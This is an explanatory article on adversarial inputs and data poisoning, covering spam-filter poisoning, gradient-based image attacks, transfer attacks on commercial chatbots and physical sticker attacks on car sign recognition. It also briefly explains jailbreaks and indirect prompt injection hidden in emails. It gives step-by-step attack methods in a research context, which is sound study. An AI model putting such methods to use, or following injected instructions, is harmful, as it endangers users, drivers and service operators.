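# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems

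## What are adversarial inputs and data poisoning?

Adversarial inputs and data poisoning are two kinds of attack on computer systems that learn from data. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or built so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, or the particular answer the attacker wants. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers study both under the name adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack by adversarial input "evasion" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of these attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

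Both attacks exploit an assumption behind most machine learning, that the process producing the data does not adapt to the model. *Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) points out that this assumption fails in spam, fraud and intrusion detection. Spammers, fraudsters and intruders change their behavior to get past the model, so its performance can drop quickly after deployment.

### Training and use

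A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. To build one, developers collect examples, label each with its correct category, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model to minimize its errors on those examples. They usually test the model on examples held back from training, then deploy it to label new inputs.

A spam filter is a classifier simple enough to follow by hand. SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, learns from a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail. For each word it compares two shares: *s*, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and *h*, the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's spam score is

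*s* / (*s* + *h*)

A word found only in spam scores 1, a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5. The program pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few occurrences are weak evidence. To classify a new message, the program combines the scores of the most informative words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message at 0.15 or below as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure". Because spam changes, an organisation retrains such a filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail received since the last training.

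A language model goes through more stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, people write example answers for it to imitate, and other people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. In use, the software around the model assembles a single text for it to continue. This text contains the application developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and often documents, web pages or emails that the software has fetched. In an agent, the software also carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command, and feeds the results back to the model.

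Outsiders can supply data to spam filters and language models both during training and in use. Anyone can email an address protected by a spam filter or type a request to a chatbot. Fewer people can edit the training data directly, but a filter that retrains on incoming mail is trained partly on spammers' emails, and a language model is trained partly on text that anyone can publish on the web.

### A spam filter under attack

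A spammer can get past the filter without changing it by rewording the message to include words typical of legitimate mail. These words lower the combined score, and with enough of them the advertisement reaches the inbox. Paul Graham, an early advocate of this type of filter, doubted in 2002 that this would work, because the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, such as friends' names and the vocabulary of a trade, differ between recipients.

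Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the laboratory evidence that followed, including his own. His title uses "poisoning" for both kinds of attack, but in current terms a padded message is an adversarial input because it does not change the filter. In tests he presented in 2004, he padded a short spam with random words, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. Feedback made a large difference. He sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter. Blocking remote images stops this method.

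Other early results depended heavily on the filter and the choice of words. Wittel and Wu got a spam message past SpamBayes by adding only 50 common English words, but the same approach failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters rely on. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that adding random or common words did nothing against a plain filter of this type, but adding words more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam worked. Small design choices could also help the spammer. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explained that the filter POPFile counted every appearance of a word, so ten repetitions weighed ten times as much as one.

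The spammer can also change the filter itself. Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 (2%) of the spam messages and 180 (18%) of the legitimate ones. The word therefore scores 0.10, which counts strongly in a message's favour. The attacker then sends 200 more spam messages containing the word, the recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter retrains. The word now appears in about 18% of spam, so its score rises to 0.50 and it no longer helps genuine invoices get through the filter.

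In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned the SpamBayes filter in the laboratory, using a public archive of real email. Each planted message contained a large list of words, in one version an entire English dictionary of 98,568. With 101 such messages added to 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1%, the filter held back so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. That percentage somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the planted messages were so long. In the dictionary version, 204 of them contained seven times as many words as all the original mail together, so a poisoning rate means little unless one knows what it is a share of, such as messages or words.

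They also tried a narrower version of the attack. For instance, a dishonest contractor might try to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of the names of the rival's company, products and staff. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and planted 300 messages against each. Guessing 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

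Using a corrupted filter to deliver spam took far more effort in Graham-Cumming's own experiment. He set a filter to learn from its own classifications and flooded it with one-word spam messages, each containing a different random string, to dilute the scores of the words that marked spam. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 out of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. He judged such attacks to be "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Work by Nelson and colleagues two years later weakens the claim that they are impractical, because making a filter useless turned out to take much less effort than getting it to deliver spam.

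### Neighbouring attacks

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection also work through a model's inputs, and some jailbreaks are produced by the same search methods as adversarial images. The two differ in who supplies the text and for what purpose. A jailbreak comes from the user, who words a request to get around the developer's restrictions on the model. For example, a user might get an email assistant to write a fraudulent message that it would normally refuse to write.

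In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read while working, such as an incoming email. The model may then follow them as though its user had given them, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compare it to the decades-old flaw that lets attackers enter database commands through a web form.

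Ordinary hacking does not require a weakness in the learned model. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and switches off the spam filter has attacked the computer it runs on. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional security taxonomies, although an intruder can combine the two kinds of attack, for example by breaking into a server to alter the training data stored there.

### Aims, knowledge and access

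The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops other people from getting useful service, as the dictionary messages did. An integrity attack makes the model give the output the attacker wants, as when a reworded spam message passes for ordinary mail. A confidentiality attack, which NIST files under "privacy", extracts information about the training data, the model itself or the documents the model can access. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, the aim of most jailbreaks.

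The definitions of these categories have changed over time. Nelson and colleagues called any attack that made the filter reject good mail an availability attack, including the attack on a single rival's bid. Under the NIST definitions, the bid attack fits better under integrity because the filter still works for everyone else.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its internal values and training data. In a black-box attack, they can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial product, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst possible opponent. The white-box label can overstate how much an attacker needs to know. Vassilev and colleagues class the 2008 poisoning of SpamBayes as white-box,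 but the dictionary version required only a general idea of how such filters learn and a guess at the victim's language.

Access is a separate matter from knowledge. An attacker may be able to do one or more of the following:

- change the inputs that a deployed model receives
- send it queries and see the answers
- add or alter training data, with or without control of the labels
- alter the model itself or the code that trains it
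- edit outside material, such as web pages, that a language model will read at work

Nelson and colleagues assumed a spammer with limited control over the training data. He could write the body of a message but not its headers, and every message he planted was labeled "spam" in training. When an attacker has no control over the labels and they also look right to a person checking them, the attack is called clean-label poisoning. It tends to require more planted examples, but it is closer to what an outsider can do.

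### Three meanings of loss of control

Accounts of these attacks often warn of "loss of control", and the phrase covers three different situations.

A machine may act on a false reading. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. The attacker caused the error without driving the car, which would have steered correctly if given a correct image.

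An attacker may direct the system. This is the danger with agents, because a hijacked agent can carry out a series of actions the attacker chooses, using whatever permissions its owner has given it.

Or nobody may be able to correct the system. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020), an industrial security entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines this as a sustained or runaway condition in which operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has stopped. Its example is an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, which broke parts of the control system and led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace. The entry does not mention AI. A separate entry, MITRE's *Denial of Control*, covers cases in which operators are temporarily locked out, while the process may continue in a state they do not want. A car misled by one altered sign meets neither definition,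 so showing that a model can misread a sign does not show that its operators would be unable to stop it.

### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about these attacks varies widely in strength. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model under conditions they set. The poisoning of SpamBayes was a demonstration of this kind. The program was widely used, but the mail came from an archive and the researchers added the planted messages to the training set by hand. Researchers can use such experiments to measure an attack's success rate precisely and show why it succeeds, but they cannot show that an outsider would get the same access.

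Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers tested an attack on a product in use, the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. The researchers trained a copycat model and used what they learned from it to get past the real system. The test showed that a commercial filter could fail under black-box conditions, where attackers have no access to the model's internals, though no criminal attack followed from it.

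Attacks by hostile parties are the only direct evidence of what criminals and other opponents do. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google, describes both adversarial inputs and data poisoning aimed at Gmail's spam filter. One spammer hid a list of reputable web domains in a part of the email that Gmail did not display, so that the filter would weigh text the reader never saw. Other groups tried to poison the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Vassilev and colleagues also list large campaigns to poison Gmail's filter, but they date them to around 2016 and describe attackers sending millions of emails, so the two accounts may concern different events. Neither reports how much extra spam reached users' inboxes. Hostile attacks are often the most poorly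 measured, because the attackers publish nothing and the companies they target choose what to disclose.

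## How does a small change to an input cause misclassification?

A spammer who pads a message with harmless words moves the filter's score a little with each word. An image classifier also adds up many small pieces of evidence, one or more numbers for every pixel, and an attacker can change all of them at once by amounts too small to see. Most research on adversarial inputs uses images because the size of a change is easy to measure and anyone can see that the picture still shows the same thing.

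### The attacker's problem

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

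An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as

maximise *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss. The perturbation δ has size ‖δ‖, which can be at most ε. This attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success.

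In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label *t*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the work that introduced the term "adversarial examples", looked for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network labels *x* + δ as *t*

The altered image must be a valid picture, with every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label every photograph in a varied set "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations designed for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

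Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

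None of the three norms matches human perception exactly. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference to a viewer but can produce a large value on all three. An attack success rate also means little unless the norm and the limit on the change are stated. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

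### A worked example

Consider a classifier with a single layer and no non-linear step. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values in a 100-by-100 greyscale picture by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a cat scores +1.5.

The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together, the changes to 10,000 pixels lower the score by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the label becomes "dog". A change of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file, which is hard to notice.

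Random noise is a poor attack because most of its effects cancel out. If the attacker had chosen at random whether to darken or brighten each pixel, the typical shift would have been 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from the deliberate attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if each of *n* pixels may change by ε and the weights have average size *m*, the score can move by ε × *m* × *n*. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. If ε × *m* is 0.0002, for example, the score of a 100-pixel thumbnail can move by only 0.02.

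Whether a change counts as small also depends on the norm used to measure it. The perturbation in the example has an L∞ size of 0.02, an L2 size of 2 and an L0 size of 10,000. Turning a single black pixel white has a size of 1 in all three norms and moves the score by only 0.01.

### Following the gradient

In a network with many layers, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels, so an attacker cannot read directly from the weights which way to change each one. Instead, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Developers use backpropagation to compute gradients with respect to the weights when they train a network, and the same procedure gives the gradient with respect to the image.

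Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and uses backpropagation to find the gradient ∇*L* with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The attacker then changes every pixel by ε, the maximum allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label instead and subtracts the step. On a linear classifier, this method reproduces the worked example exactly.

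The attack needs only one gradient, yet it was effective on the undefended networks of the time. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but the digits remain legible because they are almost pure black and white. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

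One step can miss because the gradient describes the slope only at the starting image. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Suppose ε is 8 grey levels and α is 2. A pixel that starts at level 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels then reverse the sign of the gradient at this pixel, the next step lowers it to 106. Attackers usually run the search from several random starting points within the limit.

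The difference between single-step and multi-step attacks is clearest on networks built to resist them. Mądry and colleagues hardened a classifier of small colour photographs by training it on adversarial inputs. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% after the single-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Testing only with the faster single-step attack would have overestimated the classifier's resistance. Mądry and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

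Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising one expression:

‖δ‖ + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ)

The function *g* measures how far the score of the desired label *t* is below the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant *c* sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the change small, and a search finds the smallest *c* for which the attack still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compute *g* from the network's raw scores because the probabilities derived from them barely change when the network is confident. In their tests, the gradient of a loss based on probabilities averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial one, so a search using that loss starts with almost no gradient to follow.

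"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" describes an attack tested in the laboratory, with full access to the network, against a defence called defensive distillation. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every image, so the defence had stopped particular search methods without removing the adversarial inputs. On Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, the attack could cause errors by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level.

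### Attacks without access to the model

All these are white-box methods, because they need the network's weights. Black-box attackers have only a service's answers to work from.

If the service returns a score for each label, the attacker can try a change and keep it if the correct label's score falls. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does this with square patches at random positions. In untargeted laboratory attacks on photograph classifiers, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous best method.

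*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which requires only the label that the model outputs. The attacker starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original image, such as a photograph of something else. The search moves this image towards the original in small random steps and rejects any step that makes the model output the original's correct label. The final image looks like the original but lies just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels.

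Label-only attacks, which see only the class the model outputs, require many queries, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) treats the number of queries as the direct measure of how serious the threat is. A long series of almost identical images may also alert the operator. Later versions need fewer queries, and *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) reports fooling Google Cloud Vision, a deployed commercial product, with a label-only method.

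Attackers can avoid most of the queries because adversarial inputs often transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations that made the first network misclassify every image gave the second an error rate of 5.9%. Enlarging them to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised that rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size produced a rate of 2.7%.

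Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned transfer into an attack on a hidden model:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to make new images in the directions where its output changes fastest, have the target label them, and retrain. Repeat this several times.
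5. Build adversarial inputs against the substitute, whose weights are known, and send them to the target.

Random noise did not work as training material for the substitute model, but the model's exact design mattered little. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images made using the substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the same approach, with only 800 queries, produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The models ran on commercial services, but the researchers had ordered them for their own accounts and so did not break into anyone's working system.

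### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might lie in tiny pockets, too rare for ordinary testing to find but scattered so densely that one lies near every image. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this could not explain transfer, in which an input that fools one network also fools another. They saw no reason why two separately trained networks would share the same pockets, let alone give the same wrong label there. They also found that when they moved an image along the gradient direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide, continuous range.

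"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier in the worked example. Developers favour nearly linear components because they make training easier, but the small effects of changing each of thousands of pixels then add up. The researchers tested this explanation by giving two simpler models adversarial inputs made for a deep network. When a linear model also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The other model was far from linear because it responded only to inputs close to stored examples. When it made a mistake, it chose the deep network's wrong label 54.3% of the time.

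Later evidence on linearity is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points at which a network's output bends along a straight path between two images. The path towards an adversarial input had more bends than a path in a random direction, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. However, Carlini and Wagner had found that the desired label's score rises almost in a straight line along the path towards an adversarial input, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if the bends are slight. They rule out exact linearity around each image, but not the rougher claim that small effects accumulate much as they do in a sum. Even the rougher claim is an incomplete explanation, since Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the initial gradient.

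*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the cause in the data. It defines a feature as any function *f* that computes a number from an image, such as how furry it looks. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero, meaning that the feature tends to point to the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still points to the correct label on average after the worst perturbation within the limit. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, so a network also learns non-robust ones, including patterns that people cannot see.

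Their main experiment tests whether such patterns carry real information:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick another label at random, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the photograph "cat".
3. File the altered photograph in a new training set as "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole collection, train a new network on it, and test that network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

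To a person, the new training set looks almost randomly labelled. Yet the new network scored 63.3% on a set with ten categories, where guessing gives 10% and a network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done little better than guessing. On a larger set of photographs, the corresponding scores were 87.9% and 96.6%. In a harder version, the researchers gave every image of one category the same wrong label, so that its visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still scored 43.7% on the ten-category set.

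They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by a hardened network. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more resistant classifier. Their account also explains why adversarial inputs made for one network can fool another, because networks trained on similar data will pick up similar hidden patterns. Of five network designs, the ones that learned most from the mislabelled set were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial inputs.

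Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two complications. Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from visible features that leaked through. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial inputs that do not exploit useful features. These inputs did not fool other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. The account therefore covers many adversarial inputs but not all. The hidden patterns may also be familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small, easily disturbed parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers.

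*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) builds on the finding that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap (superposition). An attacker can then shift one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that share its neurons, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. The paper presents superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the features account. On an artificial dataset designed with known robust and non-robust features, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, which left fewer features to overlap. This is harder to check on photographs, because nobody knows the full list of features.

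Researchers have not settled on one explanation. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the prevailing view is that a combination of causes is responsible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a geometric explanation, attributing the problem to the very large number of independent directions in which an image can vary while a network still assigns it to the same category.

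### Current image-and-text models

Chatbots that accept pictures typically contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model to process. Researchers attack commercial chatbots mainly by transfer. They alter a picture until one or more freely available encoders turn it into numbers close to those for a different picture or caption, and then send the altered picture to the commercial chatbot.

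These tests measure how often an attack fools a model and how often it steers the model to content the attacker chose. The second rate is much lower. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports tests with pixel changes of up to 8 or 16 grey levels on three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which their makers have since replaced. The attack fooled Claude 3.5 in 67% of attempts but steered it to the chosen content in only 26%. An earlier method fooled it in 52% and steered it in 7%.

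Commercial models are harder to attack this way because they differ more from the available substitutes. To compensate, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) combines several substitutes and randomly varies the image during the search. It reports better results than earlier methods on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the newer GPT-5.4.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) allows a comparison between generations. The researchers altered both photographs and their captions, using a smaller, openly available model as the substitute, and asked each commercial model whether the two matched. They used 1,000 pairs. One established attack had these success rates:

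| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 69.01% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.92% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.44% |

The attack worked less often on the newer generation of models, but it still succeeded on a third to almost half of the pairs. All four models are lightweight versions, so the figures may not apply to the full-size ones. The figures may also overstate the failures, because "no match" could sometimes be the right answer for an altered caption.

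An attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another, since models of modest size can differ widely. In laboratory tests on open models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make one randomly chosen image pass for another. Averaged over four runs, the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when the limit on changes to the image was larger, but about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any limit.

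*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports the most recent tests, in which researchers submitted altered pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the same browser pages that ordinary customers use. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work on products in use in 2026, but not how often it does.

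## Do adversarial inputs work on vehicles, cameras and security software?

Attacks on vehicles are harder than attacks on image files, although some commercial cars have failed badly in tests. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot controls every pixel, but someone trying to fool a car controls only an object in the street, which the car's camera turns into pixels under conditions that nobody can predict exactly. Attackers of security software don't have this problem, because a malicious program reaches the detector exactly as its author wrote it.

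### What a physical attack must survive

As a car approaches a traffic sign, the sign gets larger in the camera's picture and its angle changes. Sun and shadow alter its colours. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and fine detail disappears at a distance. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that physical perturbations therefore have to be much larger than digital ones, which makes them easier for people to notice.

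The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation, a method introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over many simulated views of the object, not just on one image:

minimise the average of *L*(θ, *v*(*x*′), *t*) over random views *v*

As before, *L* is the loss and *t* is the label the attacker wants, but *x*′ is now the altered sign. Each view *v* is a random combination of changes to the picture, such as tilting, shrinking and brightening it. A second condition limits how different the altered sign may look from the original, again on average over the views.

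At each step, the attacker's program draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each, and adjusts the sign in the direction that helps most across the batch. A pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly, so the program changes it. One team drew 32 new views at each of 3,000 steps, or 96,000 views in total. Attackers can also add a penalty for colours that printers reproduce poorly.

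The method also works on solid objects if the views come from a three-dimensional model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

### From stickers to a commercial car

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks were a real danger to cars. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported an attack on a real stop sign using only black and white stickers. A research classifier gave the sign the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

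A classifier only has to label a sign, but a car must first use a detector to find the sign in a wide view of the road. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by the makers of the stickers and found that their signs didn't fool standard detectors. Other researchers soon printed stop signs that fooled two widely used detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) used a sticker with small dots to change the camera's view instead of altering the sign.

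All these targets were research models. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested a commercial car whose recognition software they could not inspect. They worked at Harman, a company that supplies the car industry, and built their signs in stages:

1. They trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed limit signs and used them to design about 1,500 altered signs. They kept the changes to shades of grey, so that they would look like wear or sun damage.
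2. They displayed each sign on a television, photographed it from different angles and distances, and gave the photographs to a second classifier.
3. They kept about 100 signs that fooled the second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly.
4. They chose a smaller set by hand, printed it at full size and placed the signs around a test track.

The car passed the signs at 30 to 70 km/h while Morgulis and colleagues recorded the output of its sign recognition system. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some signs unexpectedly froze the system for about a minute. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system froze or reported the false speed limit, and as a failure if it ignored the sign.

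The 40% applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection. Before the selection, the researchers had expected fewer than 5% of their designs to fool the car. But an attacker needs only one sign that works, and can do most of the selection indoors.

### Four commercial vehicles

A test on one car is weak evidence about other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not say which result belonged to which car. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one did both), which gave five functions to attack.

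The researchers tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a genuine sign are meant to stop the car from detecting it. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the 2017 sticker method, and designed each against two openly available detectors. This gave six patterns for each of the five functions, or 30 combinations, each of which they ran three times. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons, with the car driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away.

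Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred between research models.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One came from the 2017 sticker method, which had transferred in 18.9% of cases in its original tests. The attack with the highest transfer rate in its original tests, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle with it.

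### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Earlier studies usually measured the share of video frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues instead asked whether the car displayed the right sign when the driver needed it. The display has to show a stop sign before the car reaches the sign. The tested cars showed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, since the limit applies from that point on.

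Measuring this way, they found an undocumented feature. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there, because their software had stored the sign and its position and cleared the record only once the car had passed that position.

Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder, because the stickers have to work at every moment when the software could store the sign. It helps an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that does not exist, because one false detection is enough. Suppose the car has *m* chances to store a sign and the attack works with probability *p* at each one:

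hiding succeeds with probability *p*ᵐ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* = 0.5 and five chances, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Counting frames would score both attacks at 50%. The full measure uses a separate success rate for each stretch of road and calculates the number of chances from the car's speed and the time the software needs to store a sign.

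Wang and colleagues then rescored published hiding attacks on research detectors, in which the attacker had full knowledge of each detector. The 2017 sticker method's success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% under the new measure. The method had hidden the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where a car that remembers signs would have stored it. Another attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

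Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only vulnerable car had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the research models must also matter. The formulas also treat each chance as independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at one moment will probably fool it at the next.

The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the study's reasoning, a car that remembers signs had far more chances to detect and store the sign in the parking garage than it would have on an ordinary road.

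Tests on two commercial cars have since supported the prediction that false signs would work better than hidden ones. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but are labelled as traffic signs by detectors. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning of children crossing. The researchers drove past each set-up ten times, clearing the car's memory between runs, and the attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

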